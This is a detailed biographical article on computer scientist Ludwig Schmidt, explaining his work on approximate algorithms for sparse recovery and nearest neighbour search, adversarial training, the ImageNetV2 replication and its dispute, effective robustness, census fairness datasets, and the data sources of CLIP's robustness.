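# Ludwig Schmidt: career, research and public views on reliable AI

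## MIT: why approximate algorithms work on noisy data

Ludwig Schmidt is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems learn from data and whether they stay accurate outside researchers' tests. He teaches at Stanford University as an assistant professor and also works on the technical staff of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. People usually rely on test scores when deciding whether to trust an AI system, and he has spent much of his career studying how reliable those scores are. In the abstract of his 2020 Caltech seminar talk, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, he described the aim as understanding the main obstacles to "safe, dependable, and secure machine learning".

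Training data are the examples a model learns from. Test data are examples that its developers hold back to measure how well it has learned, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that many teams use to compare their models. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. For example, a pedestrian detector might be trained on daytime photographs of Californian streets and then used on a snowy night in Minnesota. A high score on more Californian photographs gives little idea of how well it will work there.

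Schmidt came to these questions from the theory of algorithms. The University of Washington's faculty profile, *Ludwig Schmidt*, lists his degrees and early posts. Stanford Data Science's *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt at the Causal Science Center Conference* places his research roles at Anthropic before his arrival at Stanford, but a biography for SILO, a seminar series at the University of Wisconsin, lists the Stanford and Anthropic posts as both current.

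| Years | Institution | Degree or post | Honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 2011 | University of Cambridge | BA, computer science | |
| to 2013 | MIT | Master's, computer science | |
| to 2018 | MIT | PhD, computer science, under Piotr Indyk | ICML best paper award (2015); Google PhD fellowship (2016); Sprowls dissertation award |
| 2018 to 2021 | UC Berkeley | Postdoctoral researcher with Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht | Microsoft Simons fellowship (by early 2020) |
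| before 2021 | Toyota Research | Visiting research scientist, robotics team | |
| from 2021 | University of Washington | Assistant professor | |
| by May 2025 to present | Stanford University | Assistant professor, Computer Science and Stanford Data Science | |
| before Stanford, and at present | Anthropic | Research roles; member of the technical staff | |

Schmidt's current Stanford University profile also lists a best paper award at NeurIPS, a best paper finalist spot at CVPR (both large AI conferences) and a new horizons award at EAAMO, a conference on algorithms and access to opportunity.

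Schmidt's doctoral work began with the question of why crude methods solve many machine learning problems well enough in practice when those problems look intractable in theory. In his 2018 thesis, *Algorithms above the noise floor*, he proposed that the computational difficulty mostly arises below the noise floor, the level of error in the data beneath which a more exact answer brings no statistical gain. For example, a calculation correct to the microgram is no use to someone weighing flour on a scale that errs by five grams. If so, an approximate algorithm can avoid most of the difficulty without losing statistical accuracy.

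### Sparse recovery and the price of exact projection

He worked this out most fully for sparse recovery, the task of reconstructing a signal that has few non-zero entries from a small number of noisy measurements:

y = Ax + e

The unknown signal x is a list of n numbers, at most k of which are non-zero. The known matrix A has m rows, and each row gives the weights for one measurement, which is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The vector y contains the m readings, and e is the noise in them. When m is much smaller than n, infinitely many signals fit the readings, so the problem is solvable only because x is known to be sparse. A robust method returns an estimate whose distance from x is at most a constant times the size of e.

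Recovering a signal with n entries, k of them non-zero, in general takes on the order of k × log(n/k) measurements, and no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. *Approximation Algorithms for Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2014), by Chinmay Hegde, then a colleague at MIT, Indyk and Schmidt, starts from this bound. For 10,000 entries of which 100 are non-zero, it gives 100 × ln(100), or roughly 460 measurements, ignoring constant factors. The logarithmic factor arises because the positions of the non-zero entries are unknown, and there are about 10^242 ways to place 100 of them among 10,000. Most of those placements never occur in real signals. Bright pixels, for example, clump together, and radio transmissions come in bursts. If the structure of the signal permits few enough placements, the logarithmic factor disappears and on the order of 100 measurements suffice.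 At least 100 are still needed, because 100 unknown values require 100 equations even when their positions are known.

The standard way to find the signal is projected gradient descent, which in this setting runs as follows.

1. Start with an estimate of zero.
2. Subtract from the readings y what the current estimate would have produced. The remainder is the part of the data still unaccounted for.
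3. Multiply the remainder by the transpose of A and add the result to the estimate. This is the gradient step, and it moves the estimate in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. It usually leaves all 10,000 entries non-zero.
4. Project: replace the estimate with the nearest vector that has the permitted structure. Then return to step 2.

The loop works if A nearly preserves the length of every vector with the permitted structure, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Step 3 then adds back a blurred copy of what the estimate still lacks, and step 4 removes most of the blur. For ordinary sparsity, the projection simply keeps the 100 largest entries in absolute value and sets the others to zero. For richer structures, the projection can be the bottleneck. Finding the best set of 100 pixels that form a few connected clusters means searching over an enormous number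 of shapes. For a general graph, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm for it would also solve a vast class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

Hegde and colleagues proved that the method fails, even for ordinary sparsity, with an approximate projection, which accepts a structured vector nearly as close as the closest one. To illustrate their counterexample with numbers, suppose the signal has 10,000 entries, all zero except for a single 1, and take 460 measurements with random signs. After the first gradient step, the correct position holds a 1, while the other 9,999 positions hold small errors whose squares add up to about 21.7. The best projection keeps the 1 and discards the rest, for a squared error of 21.7. A projection that returns all zeros has a squared error of 22.7. Its distance is only about 2.3 percent greater, so a routine with a tolerance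 of 5 percent may return zero every time, and the loop then never leaves its starting point.

To fix this, they used two kinds of approximate projection in each round. A tail approximation finds a permitted set of positions that leaves out at most a constant factor more than the least any permitted set could leave out. A head approximation finds a permitted set that captures at least a constant fraction of the most any permitted set could capture. This rules out the all-zeros answer, which captures nothing. Neither guarantee implies the other. The modified algorithm applies the head approximation to the correction from the gradient step, adds the result to the current estimate, and applies the tail approximation to the sum.

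With both guarantees, the error shrinks by a constant factor in every round until it reaches the scale of the noise. If the signal is a thousand times larger than the noise and each round halves the error, ten rounds are enough, and further rounds bring almost no improvement. The basic version of the proof requires good approximations. Even with a perfect tail projection, the head projection must capture more than about 87 percent of the best possible length. Hegde and colleagues then gave a variant that converges for any constant approximation factors. Pairing the two guarantees was only partly their idea. They acknowledged a closely related algorithm for signals that are sparse in a redundant dictionary, and presented their own as needing weaker conditions. Other researchers have since used the scheme. *Discrete Optimization Methods for Group Model Selection in Compressed Sensing* (2019),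 for example, applies it to signals whose non-zero entries fall into overlapping groups.

Their test case was a grid of measurements in which the non-zero positions shift only slightly from one column to the next, as in a sequence of images of slowly moving objects. Schmidt had studied the same structure in his 2013 MIT thesis, *Model-based compressive sensing with Earth Mover's Distance constraints*. A year after the conference version of the head-and-tail paper, *A Nearly-Linear Time Framework for Graph-Structured Sparsity* (Hegde, Indyk and Schmidt, 2015) gave a more general result. It treated the entries of a signal as the nodes of a graph and allowed any set of non-zero positions that forms a small number of connected pieces. This includes clusters in an image and the tree-shaped patterns in a photograph's wavelet representation.

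For an image, the number of measurements is then on the order of s + g × log(d/g), where s is the number of non-zero pixels, g is the number of clusters and d is the size of the image. Suppose the 100 non-zero entries of the earlier example are pixels in a 100-by-100 image. If they form five clusters, the formula gives about 138. If each pixel stands alone, it gives about 560, so the cluster structure does not reduce the number of measurements.

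Hegde and colleagues recast the two projections as a network-design problem called the prize-collecting Steiner tree. Each node has a prize, equal to the square of its coefficient, and each edge has a cost. The goal is to connect high-prize nodes through low-cost edges and leave out the rest. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, but a good approximation algorithm had existed since 1995. Hegde and colleagues extended it from one tree to several and made it run in time nearly proportional to the size of the input. In their experiments, which included an angiogram and an image of text, the method ran more than ten times faster than earlier algorithms with provable guarantees. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that the paper had won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

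### Training models: hardness in the far decimals

Sparse recovery is an instance of constrained optimization, in which the answer must lie in a prescribed set, but Schmidt's thesis was broader. In MIT CSAIL's announcement of his thesis talk, *Why Do Approximate Algorithms Work Well in Machine Learning?*, he next asked why practitioners don't compute high-accuracy solutions when they train models. Training usually means empirical risk minimization, which is finding the parameters that minimize the average error on the training data. For many classical methods this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. Practitioners nevertheless stop early, with the rough solutions of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using a few examples at a time.

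In *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2017), Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt showed that for several standard methods, including support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, any algorithm that reaches high accuracy on all inputs needs time that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of examples. For a million examples, that is on the order of a trillion steps. The result depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is substantially faster than trying every assignment of its variables.

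The proof shows why the hardness result depends on high precision. It starts from the problem of deciding whether any string in one collection of binary strings nearly matches a string in another, which takes almost quadratic time under the hypothesis. Backurs and colleagues solved this problem with three runs of a support vector machine trainer: one on each collection, and one on both together with opposite labels. The Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity, falls off so steeply that strings that do not match hardly affect one another. If there is no match, the optimal value of the joint problem is almost exactly the sum of the two separate values, and a match changes it by a tiny amount. A trainer that was fast and accurate enough to detect this change would therefore solve the matching problem quickly. The accuracy required is finer than e to the power −(ln n)², which for a million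 strings is already about one part in 10^83. No real dataset is that precise, and the hardness result does not apply to a trainer that stops at three or four correct digits.

Some of their hardness results apply at less extreme levels of precision. Training the top layer of a neural network with as many units as examples becomes hard at a relative error of 1/(4n), or one part in four million for a million examples. Sampling error often shrinks only as the square root of n, which would be about one part in a thousand, so the hardness still begins below the sampling error, but by a much smaller margin than in the earlier results. They also proved that computing the gradient for a whole batch of examples cannot be much faster than handling each example separately. That bound concerns the time a single step takes and has little to do with the precision of the final answer. The theorems rule out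 a fast, accurate algorithm that works on all data, but they leave open the possibility of one for well-behaved data, such as data with low-dimensional structure.

### Nearest neighbour search

The third problem in the thesis is finding the point in a large collection that is closest to a query. A program that searches for similar images, for example, turns each image into a list of numbers and looks for the closest list. Comparing the query with every point is slow, and the exact methods that are faster in two or three dimensions lose their advantage in hundreds. Locality-sensitive hashing is faster but may miss the closest point. It assigns points to buckets randomly, in a way that makes nearby points likely to share a bucket, and then searches only the buckets the query falls into.

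When Schmidt, Andoni, Indyk and colleagues published *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* in 2015, the hash functions with the best guarantees were so slow that evaluating one could take longer than scanning a million points. Programmers used a simpler scheme, which cuts space with random planes and has weaker guarantees. The paper analysed cross-polytope hashing, which other researchers had proposed earlier without a theoretical analysis. This scheme rotates a point at random and records which coordinate is largest in absolute value and whether it is positive or negative. Schmidt and his colleagues proved that it matches the best known guarantee. On collections of about 100,000 to 100 million points, their implementation ran up to 10 times faster than the random-plane scheme and up to 700 times faster than a full scan.

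The guarantee depends on c, the ratio of the distance to an unrelated point to the distance to the true neighbour. When unrelated points are about as far from the query as random ones, search time grows as n to the power 1/(2c² − 1). For a million points, that factor is about 7 at a ratio of 2 and about 17,000 at a ratio of 1.1. As the ratio approaches 1, the method becomes no better than a full scan. This problem has no measurement error, so "noise floor" applies only by analogy. Near-ties are hard to separate, and which of them the search returns seldom matters in an application.

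Schmidt concluded that approximation guarantees explain much of the good performance of such methods in practice. The qualification "much" is fair, because the fast implementation replaced true random rotations with a faster imitation, and its designers had only experimental evidence that the two were equivalent. The theoretical advantage also requires a very fine division of space. By a lower bound that Schmidt and his coauthors proved, a scheme of this kind has to divide space into more than 100,000 parts before its exponent comes down to 0.2, against an ideal of 0.143. *Polytopes, lattices, and spherical codes for the nearest neighbor problem* (2019) reports that random planes still appear to win in some applications with moderate-sized collections, because they are so quick to compute. Even so, *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a survey, presents the scheme as the practical counterpart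 of the slow optimal one.

MIT CSAIL's *Google Names Ludwig Schmidt as 2016 PhD Fellow in Machine Learning* (2016) links the fellowship to Schmidt's research on faster algorithms for sparse recovery, nearest neighbour search and distribution learning, which means estimating a probability distribution from samples.

### What the noise floor leaves unexplained

In his thesis, Schmidt interprets three results as one phenomenon, in which problems become computationally hard only when the required accuracy is finer than the noise level. For sparse recovery, there is an algorithm that reaches the noise level, and for model training, there is a conditional proof that going far beyond it takes a lot of computation. For nearest neighbour search, there is an analysis of a method that already worked. This interpretation is plausible, but no single theorem in the work establishes it, and a new problem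 would need its own proof.

The positive results also depend on assumptions about the data. The recovery theorem requires a matrix A that preserves the lengths of structured signals. Random matrices do this with high probability. An engineer designing a sensor can often use one, but a statistician given a table of correlated medical variables cannot choose the matrix. The signal must also have, at least approximately, the structure that the algorithm assumes.

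The research leaves a larger gap in explaining deep learning. Schmidt named the optimization of non-convex functions among the successes that needed explaining, and training a neural network is the best-known case. But the 2017 theorems about minimizing a network's error apply only when the lower layers are fixed and the top one is adjusted, so they do not explain why gradient descent finds good settings for all the layers at once.

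Even a complete explanation of why approximate algorithms work on noisy data would apply only to the data at hand. An estimate can be as accurate as the noise in its training data allows and still fail under distribution shift, because the noise floor measures only the random error in one source of data. Schmidt had meanwhile begun work at MIT on adversarial training, which prepares a model for inputs deliberately altered to fool it. In that setting, the data in use differ from the training data by design.

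The thesis won him MIT's George M. Sprowls Award, which goes to the best doctoral theses in computer science, according to MIT CSAIL's *Students Honored for Outstanding Doctoral Theses*. Caltech's 2020 biography of him also lists the Microsoft Simons fellowship but doesn't link it to any particular work.

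## Berkeley and Toyota: testing whether accurate models are reliable

Schmidt's first work on reliability dealt with adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to fool a model. For example, a tiny change to each pixel in a photograph of a cat can cause a classifier that previously labelled it correctly to label it "dog", even though the photograph looks the same to a person. Most defences at the time targeted particular attacks, so a different attack might still succeed.

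Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the guarantee they wanted. Schmidt was one of the five authors, all then at MIT, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018. They wrote the goal of training as:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel by more than 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The inner maximization finds the permitted alteration that raises the current model's loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs. If training drives this worst-case loss close to zero, almost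 no permitted alteration can fool the model, whichever attack produces it.

For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the same method as in Schmidt's work on sparse recovery, but with a trivial projection. Each round moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any pixel that has passed the limit to that limit. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, so the search could easily stop at a low one. To check this, they started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that a network that withstands this attack will withstand any other attack that relies on gradients alone. The evidence is experimental and covers only alterations inside S. A small rotation of the image, for example, falls outside S. Schmidt studied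 such alterations with some of the same colleagues in 2019.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2 percent to 6.4 percent under a simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8 percent on clean digits and 89.3 percent against the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it scored 87.3 and 45.8 percent. An ordinary network reached 95.2 percent on clean CIFAR-10 images, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked ones.

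Mądry and colleagues hoped that robust deep networks were "within current reach". By 2024, larger networks and synthetic training images had raised the best CIFAR-10 result to a little over 70 percent at the same pixel limit, a large gain that still left the problem unsolved. The problem also appeared in language models, and Schmidt co-wrote a 2023 paper on adversarial inputs to models trained to be harmless.

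### Why robustness takes more data

The CIFAR-10 network could correctly classify nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47 percent of new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* whether a dataset big enough for ordinary accuracy might be too small for robustness.

They proved that this can happen in a simple setting. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The average example is θ in one class and −θ in the other, and a typical entry of θ has size 1. Every entry also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about d^(1/4), ignoring constants. With 10,000 entries, the noise in each is roughly ten times the signal. A single labelled example is still enough to build a classifier with an error of at most 1 percent, because the noise largely cancels when the classifier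 adds up evidence from all the entries.

An attacker who can shift every entry by a small amount ε prevents this cancellation. The classifier uses the entries of its one training example as weights, and those weights are mostly noise. By pushing each entry against the sign of its weight, the attacker makes all the noisy weights pull the total the wrong way. Averaging n training examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the number of examples needed grows with the square of the noise:

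n ≈ constant × ε² × √d

For a fixed ε, increasing the number of entries d from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the number of examples needed for robust accuracy by ten, while ordinary accuracy still takes one example. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log d, so a better training method can't remove the gap in this setting.

The details of the data matter a lot, and real photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. In their other theoretical model, every entry is either +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to stay accurate under attack. But rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values removes small alterations, so the extra examples are no longer needed. Adding such a step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the data it needed. For CIFAR-10,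 a shortage of data is still a plausible partial explanation, but the theorem does not establish it.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, showed that much of the extra data can be unlabeled. Part of a model's robust error depends on whether its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, and checking that doesn't require knowing the right answer. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where more training data lowers a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

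### New test sets for old benchmarks

As a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, Schmidt turned to failures that occur without an attacker. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Models tested on ImageNet sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Repeatedly choosing the model that scored best could have produced models that did better on those test images but not on others.

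Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the paper behind the Caltech talk. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection and matched the mix of keywords within each class, with two of the researchers taking the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, with upload dates from a similar period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and ticked those that showed a given object. The team then picked ten photographs for each class, matching the original set's spread of selection frequencies (the share of workers who ticked each photograph), and removed mislabelled ones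 by hand. The resulting 10,000 images are known as ImageNetV2.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
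| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The rankings hardly changed, which is hard to square with simple overfitting to the test set. If later models owed their scores to years of tuning on the old images, much of their lead should have vanished on new ones. Instead the lead grew slightly. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted this line:

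new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70 percent on the old test would get about 57.5 percent on the new one, and a model that scored 80 percent would get about 68.6, so a ten-point lead would grow to about eleven. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Chance can't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point. But the rankings and slope would be the same if reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, so they can't rule out that kind of overfitting.

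John Miller, a doctoral student of Recht and Moritz Hardt, later reached the same conclusion for language. His *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022) describes rebuilding the test set of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, and finding no sign of overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. Miller, Schmidt, Hardt, Recht and Horia Mania had suggested that the similarity of competing models' predictions helps explain the lack of overfitting. Picking the best of a hundred similar models is much less likely to select one that fits the test set by chance than picking the best of a hundred unrelated ones.

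Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. To check this, they assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they used the ten photographs in each class with the highest selection frequencies, but 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2. The labels in both sets had passed the same review, so a seemingly minor choice about which correctly labeled photographs to keep changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

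### The dispute over the ImageNet drop

The main objection also rests on that sensitivity. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued that the matching step itself had made ImageNetV2 harder. Three of the six authors, Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry, had worked with Schmidt on the 2018 sample-size paper.

With only about ten workers per photograph, the measured selection frequency is noisy. Suppose eight out of ten workers tick a photograph from Flickr and eight out of ten tick one from ImageNet. The Flickr pool contains many poor pictures, so an eight there is more often a lucky score for a picture whose true rate is seven in ten, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered out poor pictures, so an eight there is more often an unlucky score for a picture whose true rate is nine in ten. Matching the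 two sets on measured frequency therefore leaves the new test set with worse pictures. In a toy version of the process with ten workers, only about 71 percent of the new set has the quality of ImageNet, and the other 29 percent resembles the unfiltered pool.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, whereas the original team had measured 71 and 73 percent. Reweighting the new photographs to match the old ones cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 workers leave some noise, and a statistical model that allowed for it reduced the unexplained drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. The unexplained drop could be smaller still, because the correction ignores that some workers select more photographs than others, and because the ImageNet photographs had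 passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

This correction weakens the claim about the size of the drop more than the claim about overfitting. The slope of the line falls from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Later models no longer improve more on the new images than on the original ones, but they don't clearly improve less. The uniform kind of overfitting could now explain at most the remaining 3.6 points.

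A study from Schmidt's group that year bears on the dispute, although it doesn't cite Engstrom and colleagues. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured how well people do on both test sets. Five of the authors trained themselves on the 1,000 classes, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog-show judge about the breeds. They then labelled 1,000 images from each set, mixed together. An answer counted as correct if it named any of the objects that the reviewers accepted for that image. Each person's scores on the two sets were within one point of each other, but the models' scores still dropped by 5 to 8 points.

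Trained people can therefore classify the new photographs as well as the old, so a model could in principle do the same. This is good evidence that the models have a real weakness. It doesn't show that ImageNetV2 faithfully replicates ImageNet, because the new photographs could be slightly less clear without affecting an expert who studies each one for half a minute. The participants were also few and unusually motivated, and three of them had reviewed the images before, though more than six months earlier. How much of the models' drop in accuracy would remain in a perfectly matched replication is still disputed.

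Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected better labels for the original images and found that recent models had improved substantially less than their scores suggested. The models may have been learning the quirks of ImageNet's labelling procedure. A replication that used the same procedure could not have detected this, because it would have reproduced those quirks. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that, on relabelled ImageNetV2 images, each extra point of ordinary accuracy went with only about 0.58 points under the improved labels.

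Researchers are still correcting ImageNet's labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 12 percent of the labels on the original ImageNet test images are wrong, and found that the errors carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet. The problem is worst among the images that are hardest for models. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 23 percent accuracy on a selection of hard images from ImageNetV2, but 45 percent on the subset with verified labels.

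### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data follows accuracy on old data so closely, a higher score on shifted data may only mean that a model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that falls from 80 to 75 percent and another that falls from 90 to 76. The latter scores higher on the shifted data but loses far more. Schmidt was the senior author of the paper, which separates the two effects with a quantity called effective robustness:

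ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β predicts shifted accuracy from the trend among 78 models built without a robustness technique. For example, if the trend predicts 63 percent on shifted data and the model scores 68, its effective robustness is 5 points. A technique could raise this number by making a model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore checked whether a model with the technique did better than the same model without it, which they called relative robustness.

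Schmidt and his colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added blur, simulated snow or adversarial alterations. Others used unmodified images, such as ImageNetV2, photographs of household objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring frames of a video. Techniques that helped with synthetic changes mostly did little for natural ones. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to image corruptions was 0.24, and for robustness to adversarial attacks it was −0.05.

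Adversarial training, the defence Schmidt had helped to develop three years earlier, generally did poorly here. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models. The technique did better on some other shifts, so how useful it looks depends on which ones the testers choose. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

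Training on much more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, training on 300 million extra images reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same images gained nothing. Shrinking the ordinary ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left models on the same trend line, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues suggested that the diversity of the data or the quality of its labels might matter. A year later, OpenAI's CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, departed from the trend by a much larger margin.

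The selection bias in ImageNetV2 affects this measure less than it affects the raw drop, because a bias that lowers every model's score by a similar amount moves the trend line but barely changes each model's distance from it. The trend also extends well beyond ImageNet. Miller reports that when more than 100,000 models were evaluated on over 60 distribution shifts, most of the shifts produced a similar straight line. He concluded that new algorithms alone were unlikely to remove the drops.

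### Census data and the Toyota post

The last Berkeley project examined research on fairness, which studies whether algorithms treat groups equally, with the same skepticism. Researchers in this field had long relied on UCI Adult, a dataset drawn from the US census in the 1990s, usually to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Miller found that a standard model is more accurate for women and for Black people in this dataset than for the population as a whole, which makes the dataset an odd starting point for studying discrimination. Far fewer people in those groups earned above the threshold, so a model could be right about them more often just by answering "no".

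*Retiring Adult* (2021), by Frances Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt, replaced it with a collection of datasets built from newer census data, covering several years and every US state. A researcher can train a model on one state and test it on another, or check whether a method that looked fair in one year still does in a later one. Both are tests of distribution shift, this time in decisions about people instead of photographs. More detailed data can expose failures under these shifts, but it can't determine which definition of fairness a decision should meet.

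The work won one of two New Horizons awards at the first EAAMO conference in 2021. EAAMO's *Past Awards* lists it under its earlier title, *Facing an Adult Problem*. The University of Pittsburgh's newspaper, the University Times, reported on the other winner and said the award goes to work that bridges research and practice.

Hardt and Recht were Miller's official advisers, but in his thesis Miller calls Schmidt a "de facto third advisor" and praises his willingness to take on the "most unglamorous and minute details" of a project.

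Much less is on record about Schmidt's time at Toyota. The University of Washington's profile gives no dates, supervisor or projects for his visiting post on the robotics team. The ImageNet and robustness papers list his affiliation as UC Berkeley, so they give no reason to credit those results to Toyota.

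## University of Washington and LAION: the case for better and open training data

When Schmidt became an assistant professor at the University of Washington in 2021, he and his colleagues had already tested some 200 image classifiers and found that few training techniques helped on natural distribution shifts. He came to think that the data mattered more. In his Simons Institute talk *A data-centric view on reliable generalization*, Schmidt (2023) asked whether better algorithms or better data was the more promising route to reliable neural networks. His main evidence for data was CLIP, OpenAI's image model, whose robustness he traced to its training dataset.

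### How CLIP learns

A conventional classifier learns from images that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web together with the text that accompanied them. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs and, for each image i, lowers this loss:

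loss(i) = −log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

Here s_ij is the score of image i with caption j, so s_ii is the score of the true pair. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. In a batch of four, if the true caption scores 5 and the other three score 2 each, the probability is about 87 percent. Training pushes it toward 100 percent by raising the true pair's score relative to the others. The full loss, called a contrastive loss, has a second term that does the same for each caption across the images.

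CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, an ability called zero-shot classification. It compares a photograph with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the best match. Its accuracy falls by about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the replication Schmidt helped build, while most ImageNet models lose about 12.

### Five explanations for CLIP's robustness

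CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its success did not show which difference mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, with Schmidt as senior author, tested five possible explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, language in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

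The Berkeley experiments had largely ruled out size, because shrinking ImageNet's training set did not change effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images that had both class labels and natural captions. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They then trained one model on the captions, as CLIP does, and another on the class labels of the same images. The two models followed roughly the same trend line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

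In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues did the reverse and removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust, about 15 million Flickr photographs. They first trained a network on the images alone, then turned it into an ordinary classifier using the 11 percent of photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 percent for CLIP trained on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

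Varying the prompts in more than a hundred ways, including adding random words, produced no real gain in robustness. Other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet images without text, showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation for the robustness was the kind of images in the training set. Language still helps indirectly, because captions let researchers use a wide variety of web images without labelling each one.

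Fang and colleagues argue mostly by elimination. They could not vary OpenAI's training set directly because it is private, and the model they trained on the full text of ImageNet-Captions, a much smaller dataset, reached only 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet. They also did not identify which property of a diverse dataset makes a model robust.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

ImageNet contains very few drawings, so a test set of sketches is a distribution shift for a model trained on ImageNet. It may not be one for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common.

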